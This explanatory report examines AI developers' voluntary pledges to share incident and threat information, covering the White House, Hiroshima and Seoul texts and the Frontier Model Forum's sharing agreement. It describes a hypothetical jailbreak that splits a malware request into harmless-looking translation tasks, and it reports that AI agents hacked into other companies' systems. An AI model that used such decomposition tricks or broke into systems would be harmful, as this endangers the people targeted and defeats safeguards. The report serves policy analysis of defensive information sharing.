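# AI Developers' Pledges to Share Incident and Threat Information: What Was Promised, What Was Shared and How to Check

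## Background: why governments asked AI developers to share risk information

Between July 2023 and February 2025, 26 companies signed one or both of two sets of voluntary commitments on AI safety, one negotiated by the White House and the other by the British and South Korean governments. Both sets contain a sharing pledge, a clause in which a developer promises to pass information about risks, threats or incidents to others. In October 2023 the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, also published a code of conduct with a sharing clause and invited developers of advanced AI to adopt it. All three are government-brokered commitments, meaning that officials drew them up and announced them, companies accepted them voluntarily, and a company that breaks one faces no penalty. A court is unlikely to settle whether the companies kept their word, so the answer has to come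 from other evidence, most of which is private.

### Why the information is worth sharing

When someone misuses a chatbot through a company's website, the company's servers record the account, the payment method, the prompts and the model's answers. Rival companies and governments cannot see these records. The victim sees only the end product, such as a phishing email, which doesn't show which model wrote it. The developer itself lacks such records mainly when it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because people can then run the model on their own machines.

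Different developers' safeguards also tend to fail in similar ways. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models of their time, train on overlapping text and use broadly similar methods to teach their models to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, therefore often works on a competitor's model with little change. Companies also add their own filters, so a jailbreak that gets past one company's filter may fail against another's. But an attacker can try the same prompt on five services in an afternoon, while security teams that don't share information each have to discover the jailbreak themselves.

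*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues for sharing information about capabilities and risks, as well as jailbreaks, because a developer that learns what another has found can revise its own safety policy, emergency plans or customer screening. If one company discovers that its new model gives real help with a biological weapon, a competitor has good reason to run the same test before releasing a model of similar strength.

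Governments also wanted this information because they knew so little about frontier AI. In October 2023, five days before it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published a catalogue of safety practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It described a "large information asymmetry" between those who develop frontier systems and those who oversee or use them, and added that the pace of progress made this worse. It argued that incident reports would let officials see when things go wrong and anticipate the next case. It also warned against sharing too freely. A detailed account of how to draw a dangerous capability out of a model could help someone who wants to misuse it, and information that reaches only some firms could distort competition. Officials therefore did not want everything published, and a company that withholds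 a detail has not necessarily broken a promise.

### The pledges in order

The White House acted first, announcing commitments from seven companies on 21 July 2023 (date from the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules*, 2023). Eight more companies joined in September, as listed in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed a year after the first group, as announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

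| Date | Commitment | Government | Companies that joined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House | United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 7 |
| 12 September 2023 | White House | United States | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 15 |
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima code | G7 | No list of signatories | n/a |
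| 21 May 2024 | Seoul | United Kingdom, South Korea | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu | 16 |
| 26 July 2024 | White House | United States | Apple | 16 |
| 7 February 2025 | Seoul | United Kingdom, South Korea | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia | 20 |

American officials presented the commitments as a stopgap. The White House document that sets them out, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulation on the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order on AI built on the commitments, and his successor rescinded the order. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary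 Commitments to the White House?* that this did not undo the companies' promises.

Japan started the process that produced the Hiroshima code during its year as president of the G7. In a statement on 30 October, the G7 leaders called on organisations that develop advanced AI to commit to the code (G7, 2023). The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* allows universities, civil-society groups, companies and public bodies to endorse it, but there was no signing ceremony and the document does not list those that did. The nearest thing to a signature from that autumn is a company's own declaration, such as Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, which backed the code and described it as building on what the company had already promised at the White House. Before asking whether any other developer honoured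 its endorsement, someone has to establish that it made one.

The list became international at Seoul. The UK government announced 16 signatories on the summit's opening day, including companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists all 16 by name and country. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations joined on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) identified them that day as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. They brought the total to 20, and the government's page shows no later change, although many accounts still give the number as 16.

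Only ten of the 26 companies that signed the White House or Seoul commitments signed both. Six signed only the White House commitments (Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and ten signed only the Seoul commitments, including xAI, Mistral and Zhipu. xAI cannot have broken the White House commitments, because it never made them. The number of signatories is a poor guide to how much information there was to share, because a handful of the companies hold most of the important information about dangerous capabilities. Wang and colleagues observe that the White House put the same commitments to companies with very different businesses, some of which largely do not develop models.

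### Sharing, reporting and response

People use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that large AI developers founded in July 2023 and still fund, tried to distinguish between them. A hypothetical case illustrates its definitions.

As an example of information sharing, suppose that in March, staff who test Company A's model by attacking it find that it will write working malware if the user breaks the request into a dozen harmless-looking translation exercises. Nobody has been harmed, and no rule requires the company to tell anyone, but it sends a description to other developers. Company B tries the method, finds that it works on its model too, and writes back with a variant that its staff noticed in February.

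In June a criminal uses the trick on Company A's model to produce malware that locks a hospital out of its patient records. This event meets the legal definition of an incident, so Company A must notify the legally designated authority before a deadline. This is called incident reporting, and the company may hear nothing back.

Incident response has begun by then. Within hours of the hospital's call, Company A's engineers suspend the accounts, block the pattern, save the logs and bring in outside forensic specialists. They keep working until the hospital has its records back and the vulnerability is fixed.

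The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) compares the three along four lines:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After the incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Several ways at once | One way, usually from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
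| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

A sharing pledge clearly covers what Company A did in March. The pledge's wording determines whether it also covers the June notice, because the Hiroshima code mentions incident reports but the White House commitment does not. Suspending the accounts was sensible, but it isn't evidence that the company shared anything.

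In 2023, the UK government listed reporting near-misses to public authorities among good practices. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) instead argues that anomalies, near-misses and early warnings mostly belong in voluntary sharing channels, because a duty to report them would obscure the serious cases and make companies wary of speaking openly. The companies that fund the FMF would have to file the reports, so its preference for narrow duties should carry somewhat less weight. Its worry about volume is still fair, since an authority that receives a notice for every blocked jailbreak will soon stop reading them. But under the FMF's arrangement, officials would hear about Company A's March discovery only if Company A chose to tell them.

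Cybersecurity has had an institution for ongoing exchange since the late 1990s, the Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). The Clinton administration called for such centres in a 1998 directive on critical infrastructure, and American financial firms opened theirs the following year. Health care, electricity and other sectors have their own. When a member bank spots an attack, it sends the centre technical indicators, such as the address of the attacking server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Analysts check the submission, remove the bank's name if asked, and circulate a warning that other members can load into their defences, often automatically. A colour code on the warning sets how far recipients may pass it on. A jailbreak such as the translation trick is harder to handle this way because it can't simply be checked against a list, as a server address can. One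 person has to describe the technique and another has to try it, with small changes, on a different model. The FMF regards threat intelligence (knowledge of who is attacking, by what means, and how to recognise it) as more mature in cybersecurity than in AI.

### Three flows

Companies can share information under the pledges with each other, with governments or with the public. The UK government suggested a different level of detail for each audience in its 2023 catalogue.

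Other developers would get a limited version, made up of lessons learned, highlights of risk assessments and some details of incidents. The British paper predicted that companies would find it easier to exchange general methods than facts about a particular model, which may be commercially sensitive. The FMF runs the best-known channel for such exchanges, under an agreement its members signed in March 2025.

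Governments would get the complete version of the risk information, including details of a model before its developer trains it, notice when it reaches a risk threshold, and reports of security and safety incidents. In 2023, the British government conceded that states were still working out which authorities should receive such information, and that this limited what companies could share even where sharing was desirable. The main recipients are now the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), both of which test frontier models.

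The public would get summaries that leave out anything that exposes a weakness or teaches a dangerous method. Academics and civil-society groups, whom the White House named among the intended recipients in September 2023, mostly depend on these summaries unless a company gives them special access.

These flows can also be combined. In one route described in the British catalogue, a company gives sensitive material to a government, which then passes it to industry in aggregated or anonymised form. Company B might learn of the translation trick from an official and never know that Company A had found it. Anyone who looked only for direct contact between the two companies would wrongly conclude that no information had been shared.

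### What it takes to judge a pledge

To decide whether a company kept a pledge to share information, one has to find the pledge, the channel for sharing, evidence that information was shared through it, and the cases in which information should have been shared.

The promise is the text that the company signed or endorsed, as it stood on that date. A channel is a forum, agreement or named office through which the company could share information. People often mistake the existence of a channel for proof that the company used it. Evidence that the company shared something is much scarcer. The best kind is recipient confirmation, a statement from the supposed recipient that it received the information, and when. A company's own remark that it "regularly shares" with its peers is much weaker evidence, because it names no item, no date and nobody who could contradict it.

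Known incidents matter because a company's public silence doesn't show whether it shared information. Wang and colleagues found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the White House commitments or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out. They also note that, outside the one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof of what they did, and that some may lack the authority to disclose what they shared with a government or a competitor. If Company A says nothing in public about March, it may have warned every other developer within a day or told no one. Because of the attack on the hospital, an outsider can ask Company B whether it had a warning before June, and Company B can answer.

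## What the White House, Hiroshima and Seoul texts require

Suppose Company A found the translation trick in March and told nobody before the criminal used it in June. Whether it broke a promise depends on which text it signed or endorsed and how that text is worded. In these texts, "will" and "commit to" express a duty, "should" expresses an expectation, and "can" and "as appropriate" leave the choice to the company.

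### White House commitment 2: a duty to join a forum

The title of the second of the eight White House commitments calls for companies to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards. The translation trick clearly belongs in the last category. But the wording only requires companies to work toward sharing information, which they could do for years without achieving it.

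In the only sentence below the title that contains the words "commit to", the companies commit to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards and best practices for frontier AI safety. The text gives as an example the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST. The next sentence says the forum "can facilitate" information sharing. This wording places no duty on members to share, so a forum that wrote testing standards but never circulated a warning would still qualify.

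So Company A could meet its commitment without ever sending anyone a jailbreak. It could do so by joining a forum in September 2023, sending an engineer to its monthly meetings, helping to write a guide to red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) and adopting the guide itself. An accuser would have to rely on the commitment's title and argue that a member that has shared nothing in several years isn't working toward sharing. That is a fair complaint about years of silence, but it doesn't apply to a single silence between March and June.

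At the end of the clause, companies promise that they "will engage closely with governments", civil society and academia, "as appropriate". The verb is firm, but the engagement is part of the forum's work on standards, and a company can engage with officials by inviting them to a meeting.

Where a commitment in the White House text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model on the market in July 2023. This limit applies to the commitments on red-teaming and public reports. Commitment 2 mentions no particular models, so even a signatory with no frontier model of its own promised to join a forum.

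According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies meant the commitments to last only until regulation covered the same issues, and several US states have since passed laws on matters such as critical incident reporting. A company might claim that such a law has released it from its commitments. That claim looks weak for commitment 2, because a duty to notify a state about an incident doesn't replace an exchange of warnings between competitors.

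Summaries tend to leave all of this out. For example, CADE's *Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, among top AI firms sharing safety policies* reported that the companies "agreed to information sharing across the industry and with governments". Anyone who judges the companies against a sentence like that will find breaches that the signed text doesn't support.

### Hiroshima action 4: incidents appear in the heading

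The G7's Hiroshima Process produced a short set of guiding principles and a longer code of conduct with the same numbering. Principle 4 calls on organisations to work towards "responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" among developers, and with industry, governments, civil society and academia. It lists what they might share: evaluation reports, information on security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not), and attempts to bypass safeguards.

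The G7 code repeats the heading and sentence and adds five sentences. Under these, organisations should establish or join mechanisms for shared standards, much as in the White House text. They should also keep relevant documentation, work with others to report relevant information to the public, and share the same information with public authorities. The last sentence states that "such reporting should safeguard intellectual property rights".

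The Hiroshima code is the most likely of the three texts to cover the attack on the hospital, because neither the White House text nor the Seoul text contains the word "incident". Its coverage is still weak, because in action 4 the word appears only in the heading. The list of things to share does not mention incidents, although the phrase "including, but not limited to" allows for them. The code does not define an incident, set a deadline or name an authority to receive reports. The heading also describes reporting "among organizations developing advanced AI systems", with governments as one of several audiences. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) defines incident reporting as requiring a formal notice, so under its definition much of what action 4 describes is information sharing.

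Action 2 of the code, which covers the period after release, encourages organisations to keep "appropriate documentation of reported incidents". Under the two actions together, Company A would document the hospital attack and consider who should see the record.

The sentence on public authorities covers a wide range of information but binds companies only weakly. Because it refers back to "the aforementioned information", it covers evaluation reports and dangerous capabilities as well as attacks, which is more than either of the other texts expressly offers governments. But the company decides which authorities are "relevant" and what sharing is "appropriate". The Frontier Model Forum gives examples of this kind of voluntary contact, such as a developer informally briefing an agency on a novel capability or on early findings from its own red-teaming, on terms that suit both sides. One such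 briefing might be enough for a company to rebut a claim that it broke the pledge.

The line about intellectual property allows two readings. On the narrow reading, a company shares the warning but removes proprietary details of how it built the model. On the wide reading, it may withhold anything it regards as proprietary, including test results. The code contains no method for weighing the company's loss against the danger to others. Even on the wide reading, Company A would struggle to justify withholding the translation trick as proprietary, since the trick reveals little about how the company made its model. It would have a stronger case for withholding an account of why its filter missed the trick.

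Under action 4 of the Hiroshima code, organisations "should" share information, whereas elsewhere in the code they "commit to" devoting attention to certain risks when they test and investing in tools that reduce risk. A developer that endorsed the code has therefore accepted an expectation that it will share information, but has not quite promised to do so. The G7 governments undertook to develop proposals for monitoring tools, and that work later led to the OECD questionnaire for developers.

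### Seoul: a phrase in the preamble and a fallback for secrets

In the preamble to the Seoul commitments, as the UK government published them, the companies affirm that they will implement current best practices, including "to work toward information sharing". The phrase does not specify what information they would share or with whom. The list of best practices follows the eight White House commitments in order, from red-teaming to addressing society's greatest challenges, so the phrase can be traced to commitment 2. It keeps the first four words of that commitment's title and omits the rest of the commitment, including the duty to establish or join a forum.

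The Seoul wording on information sharing changed little for companies that had already signed in Washington. The ten that signed only at Seoul, including xAI and Mistral, never expressly promised to join an exchange. One could reasonably argue that "current best practices" must include membership of an exchange once most leading developers belong to one, but that reads a lot into the phrase.

Under paragraph VII of the Seoul text, a company "will" be publicly transparent about how it implements paragraphs I to VI, which cover its risk assessments, its thresholds for intolerable risk, its safeguards and its internal governance. It may withhold information if publication would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Unlike the Hiroshima line on intellectual property, this commercial exception contains a test, though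 the company applies it. The company "should still share" what it can't publish, in more detail, with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* took this to mean that companies would still be expected to give governments information they kept from the public. That is the natural reading, but the verb here is "should", while the commitment to public transparency uses "will".

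Paragraph VII could be read either way on whether Company A should have disclosed the translation trick. Under paragraph I, risk assessments should consider how well a company's safeguards work, and in March Company A learned that one of its safeguards didn't. On one reading, it should have told a trusted actor, since the details are too dangerous to publish. Company A could answer that paragraph VII concerns how it runs its safety programme, so it need only describe its testing procedure and can keep individual findings in-house. A finding that a model had crossed one of the company's own thresholds would be a much clearer case, since paragraphs II and IV deal with that directly.

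The Seoul text defines a home government as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. None of the 20 signatories has its headquarters in the United Kingdom, so the British government, which brokered the pledge with South Korea, is not the home government of any of them. UK AISI can receive information only as another "trusted actor", which the text does not define. If Zhipu told only the Chinese government about a dangerous capability, it would have a good case that it had kept its promise.

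The Seoul text also leaves timing open. Paragraph I mentions risk assessment before and during training, but paragraph VII sets no date or stage by which anyone should be told the results. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) sets out what a company could disclose before a large training run, either publicly or to trusted partners. These details include the expected start and end dates, computing power and capability level, and a description of the training data, including how much biological sequence data it contains. The Seoul text mentions none of them. A company could first brief its government after release and argue that this was when sharing became "appropriate".

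Under Paragraph VIII, companies should explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

Under one stricter provision, a company that changes its approach to any of the eight paragraphs "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". So a company may stop briefing its government, but it has to announce and explain the change. Outsiders can check for such an announcement if they already knew about the briefings.

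### The clauses side by side

| | White House commitment 2 | Hiroshima code, action 4 | Seoul preamble and paragraph VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is shared | Standards and best practices; the forum "can" also carry news of capabilities, risks and threats | Evaluation reports, risks, dangerous capabilities, attempts to evade safeguards; incidents in the heading only | Preamble: unspecified. Paragraph VII: how the company implements its safety commitments |
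| With whom | Forum members; governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate" | Other developers, industry, civil society, academia, the public and "relevant" authorities | Preamble: unspecified. Paragraph VII: the public, then trusted actors, including the home government |
| Trigger | None | None, although the heading mentions incidents | Paragraph VII: the company has details that it can't publish |
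| Deadline | None | None | None for sharing |
| Exceptions | "As appropriate" for engagement outside the forum | "As appropriate"; intellectual property | Increased risk; disproportionate commercial harm; "as appropriate" |
| Clearest breach | The company never sets up or joins any forum or mechanism | An endorser shares nothing with anyone over a long period | The company withholds details from the public and also from every trusted actor, or changes its approach without explanation |

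Most entries in the bottom row describe a company that does nothing at all. To prove such a failure, an accuser has to show that the company never took any such step, while the company can rebut the charge by naming one forum or one official. Late, partial or grudging sharing doesn't clearly breach any of the three texts.

### What companies wrote before Bletchley

In autumn 2023 the UK government asked leading developers to publish their policies in nine areas of safety, including "model reporting and information sharing". The government's page links to policies from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, lists six, without Inflection.

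These policies are evidence of how the companies understood the promises they had made in Washington three months earlier. OpenAI, for example, tied its red-teaming of the image generator DALL-E 3 to its voluntary commitments. British officials interpreted those promises broadly. The UK government catalogue published that day listed model reporting and information sharing among six practices that many leading companies had "committed to in July 2023". The British version of that practice included telling authorities about safety and security incidents, which the White House text does not require.

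The companies committed to less in their own policies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six of these policies with the 42 practices in the catalogue, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, and concluded that none did particularly well on sharing information with government authorities. They wrote that Amazon's policy did not discuss sharing more with governments, and that even Anthropic, which did best overall, needed to share more with outside auditors and authorities. The reviewers could judge only what each company had written down, so a developer that briefed officials privately and didn't mention it would have looked worse than it was.

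The policies did not add to the promises either. The government called its catalogue a "potential menu", and the companies' policies described their practices at the time. The policies are most useful where a company described something more specific than its pledge, because a later reader can ask whether the company still does it.

### Was the loose wording justified?

In July 2023 companies had no obvious place to report a dangerous capability, as the British government conceded that October. The Frontier Model Forum was only just starting. This would have made it hard for a pledge to name an institution that companies had to notify.

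The limits of model testing also made it hard to write a strict duty to report. Such a duty needs a threshold clear enough that two people looking at the same test results would agree on whether it had been met. The UK government catalogue cautioned that many relevant properties of models had no accepted evaluation method, and that no set of predefined tests was likely to catch every identified risk reliably. If the White House had asked companies to report any model that gives "substantial" help with a biological weapon, each company would have decided for itself what counted as substantial, so the promise would have sounded stricter but been about as loose. Companies need some discretion in any case, since a few details are too dangerous to circulate.

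These are good reasons for vagueness about capabilities. They are much weaker for incidents. Nobody needs a mature science of evaluation to notice that a hospital can't open its patient records. Three days before the G7, of which Britain is a member, issued the Hiroshima code, the British catalogue had already described what companies should report: any compromise of the organisation's security, and any event in which an AI system, released or not, causes substantial harm or comes close to it. It suggested what a report could contain, including:

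- what happened, where, and when it began and ended
- who suffered harm, and of what kind
- which models played a part
- who was responsible for the response
- how the company could have avoided the incident

It also wanted companies to report signs of more severe risks as soon as possible. The G7 could have borrowed any of this.

Terms for sharing information about capabilities could also have been more specific, at least between a few companies and one government. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* set out a voluntary pilot in which leading developers would tell a named British office about capability evaluations and computing power. It covered only new models that used especially large amounts of computing power or had especially general abilities, and companies could report before and during training and through deployment. The proposal drew on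 interviews with government staff and people at leading AI companies. It shows that a voluntary arrangement can specify a recipient, a subject and a stage of development before the science is settled.

The sharing clauses contain no duty that outsiders can easily check, though other clauses in the White House and Seoul texts do. In commitment 6 of the White House text, the companies "commit to publish reports" for all significant new models within scope, so an outsider can look for a report each time a model comes out. At Seoul, the companies undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and anyone could check online whether they had.

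By May 2024, the lack of a body to receive the information no longer justified loose wording either, because the British and American governments had both set up AI safety institutes. The Seoul text could have named these institutes, or at least any body that a home government appoints for the purpose, and set a date by which companies should make contact. Instead it mentions an "appointed body" in passing. On sharing between companies, it is vaguer than the White House text of ten months earlier, which at least required a forum. While the loose wording of 2023 was defensible for capabilities and a missed chance for incidents, the looser wording of 2024 is hard to defend for either.

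### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, and that the accord followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. A sharing pledge ought to cover events of this kind.

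None of the accord's provisions quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) contains a sharing pledge, and Crowell & Moring's summary lists none. The accord sets up four layers of control: each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator, and assigns a board committee to receive their reports. Information therefore goes up through the company and to its outside auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common auditor, so the auditors would not necessarily see problems at more than one company.

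The closest thing to a sharing clause is an agreement to meet regularly and "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". This is similar to the 2023 forum commitment, but without the sentence about what a forum can facilitate. The companies may well exchange warnings at these meetings, but they haven't promised to. Crowell & Moring thinks the meetings could raise antitrust concerns.

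A separate government framework might include more commitments to share information, but outsiders can't read its terms. In August 2026 the White House announced that it had completed this voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it would not disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The accord does not replace the 2023 commitments, because a voluntary agreement is not regulation. Commitment 2 therefore still applies to Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia. xAI never made that commitment, and it promised less at Seoul.

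## Sharing between companies through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month they signed the White House commitments. This met the one firm duty in commitment 2, to establish or join a forum. They went beyond that duty by giving the forum a mandate to "establish trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information" among companies, governments and others. But the members did not sign an agreement on how to share information until March 2025, about 20 months after the White House pledge. By then Amazon and Meta had joined.

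Legal work accounts for part of the delay. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the FMF spent the year before the signing working with its members' experts and lawyers to determine what companies could share and what legal protection they needed. That puts the start of the work around spring 2024, when the FMF was about eight months old. The announcement gives no reason for the delay before then.

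Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) tried out briefings on several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about people who misuse its models. It helped notify researchers at the other member firms. This is still the most specific public record of anything the FMF has passed on, because it identifies both the sender and the subject. But the material was already public, so at best the briefings saved those researchers some time and gave them somebody to ask.

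### What members may share, and what they may do with it

The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A vulnerability is a flaw that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as a jailbreak or data poisoning (planting harmful examples in its training data). Company A's translation trick falls into this category. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and members can share who may be responsible, how they attack and what technical traces they leave. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The FMF's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and the capacity to act autonomously.

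These categories are narrower than the title of White House commitment 2, which refers to trust and safety risks in general. A fraudster might ask a chatbot for two hundred polite payment reminders and use them to cheat pensioners. He would need no jailbreak, he would have an ordinary account, and the harm would not be large-scale in the FMF's sense. It is hard to see which of the published categories would cover a warning about him. Incidents also have no category of their own. After the hospital attack, Company A could tell other members about the jailbreak as a vulnerability and the attacker as a threat, but nothing in the published description requires it to tell them that a hospital had lost its records.

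The Frontier Model Forum also lists nine purposes for which a recipient may use what it learns. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to Company B after it receives the translation trick.

| Permitted use | What Company B could do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Profile the attackers who use the trick and the signs they leave |
| Safe development of models | Generate artificial examples of the trick and train its next model to refuse them |
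| Incident response | Prepare a plan for the day somebody uses the trick on its service |
| Model evaluations | Add the trick to its automated tests and red-teaming exercises |
| Safeguards | Make its filter read a dozen small requests together |
| Safety research | Study why splitting up a request defeats a model's training |
| Safety guidance | Revise its internal rules on what a model must withstand before release |
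| Monitoring and detection systems | Flag accounts that send suspicious runs of short translations |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check its other products for the same gap |

Several of these uses overlap. The list matters mainly because it excludes using the information to make a company's own models more capable, plan a product or win customers from the company that sent the warning. Without such a limit, few companies would talk candidly about capabilities of concern. If Company A reveals that its unreleased model can find and exploit software flaws without help, Company B learns how far ahead its rival is. Company B may use that information to design a safety test, but may not pass the information to the people who plan its next model.

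Limits on how companies use shared information will be hard to enforce. The engineers who write the safety test now know what is possible, and they attend meetings with their other colleagues. The FMF has not publicly explained how it would detect a breach.

Only an outline of the rest of the system is public. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update of February 2026, reports that the Frontier Model Forum has designed protocols and policies for each category. It also says that the Forum's legal and technical infrastructure keeps exchanges secure and confidential, protects intellectual property and ensures compliance with antitrust law. The Forum's *Privacy Notice* covers personal data that the Forum handles in its information-sharing work, so it evidently expects some of the material to identify people. That would make sense for threat information,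 which is often about particular account holders.

In June 2026 Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that all six members have joined a voluntary "side agreement" on sharing. He distinguished this private channel from what the FMF publishes on its website (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). "Voluntary" could mean only that members chose to sign, or that each also decides, item by item, whether to share anything. Under the second reading, Company A could sign the agreement and still say nothing about the translation trick.

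### The terms that outsiders can't read

The text of the agreement would settle which reading is right, but the FMF's announcement, its progress update and its brief of May 2026 only summarise it. They leave some basic questions open:

- whether a member must ever send anything, and how soon after a discovery
- who decides whether an item falls within the three categories
- whether FMF staff see the material, or only the other members do
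- whether a sender can stay anonymous
- whether a recipient may pass a warning on to a government or to a customer at risk
- what happens to a member that uses the information for something else
- whether anyone keeps a log of what each member sent and received

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear". The FMF has since published the nine uses and a short account of results, so that description is now a little too harsh, but the questions above remain unanswered.

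The FMF has good reason to keep the contents of the channel secret. Attackers could use jailbreaks that still work, and companies would stop contributing if their embarrassing failures became public. These reasons don't apply to the channel's rules. An attacker gains nothing from knowing whether members have ten days to report a jailbreak or no deadline at all. Cybersecurity centres publish the colour code they put on their warnings, and it still works well.

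The log matters most to anyone judging the pledges. If the FMF keeps one, an auditor could later confirm that Company B received a warning in April without publishing its contents. Otherwise, the evidence will be scattered across six companies' message archives, and some of it will be lost when those companies delete old records.

### What the FMF reports from the first year

In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum says its members have shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. It says this helped firms make their models and systems safer and more secure.

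A jailbreak repository is presumably a collection of prompts or techniques that have defeated some model's safeguards. It would be more useful than a single warning because a developer could run the whole collection against a new model before release, see which attacks succeed, and repeat the test after each change to the filters.

The FMF also used the shared information to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which are questions that a legitimate user and an attacker might both ask. For example, a hospital's security officer and a criminal might both want to know how a certain kind of malware spreads, and a model that refuses both is useless to the officer. The FMF produced documents on emerging practice for how models should respond to such prompts and datasets for testing models, covering cyber and biological risks. In February it planned to say more about these resources later in the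 year. It considers some of its material too sensitive to publish and wants to find ways to share it with others who work on AI safety.

In May the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results "promising" and wrote that sharing had led to concrete improvements across member firms, but it didn't describe any of those improvements.

The FMF made these statements in public, its director referred Congress to the February update, and six large companies with legal departments let them stand, so it would be surprising if nothing had passed through the channel. But the statements don't establish how much was shared. Security teams at all six firms may exchange jailbreaks every week and fix them within days, or two firms may each have uploaded a folder of old jailbreaks, while a third sent a few notes and the rest only read. The FMF gives no number of items, dates or contributors, and no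 outsider has confirmed its account. No member has provided recipient confirmation by publicly describing a particular warning it received through the FMF and what it did in response.

The examples also cover the three categories unevenly. Vulnerabilities and jailbreaks both belong to the first, and safety protocols don't obviously belong to any. The FMF states that members shared information in every category, but it gives no example of a company telling its competitors about a capability of concern. Companies would be most tempted to withhold this kind of information, since it reveals something about an unreleased product. An annual count of the items shared in each category would show whether members are sharing it, without revealing any techniques.

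### The distillation case

Journalists revealed the best-documented use of the channel. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the FMF to share information about adversarial distillation. The article also ran in Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. In distillation, a developer puts large numbers of questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers. The student picks up much of the teacher's ability for far less than it would cost to build such a model from scratch. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is adversarial when an outsider does it to a company's model against the terms of service.

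A careful copier of AI models could send a million questions to each of three companies through thousands of accounts, so that no single company sees the whole pattern. If the companies share information about how the accounts behave, they have a better chance of recognising the operation and working out who runs it.

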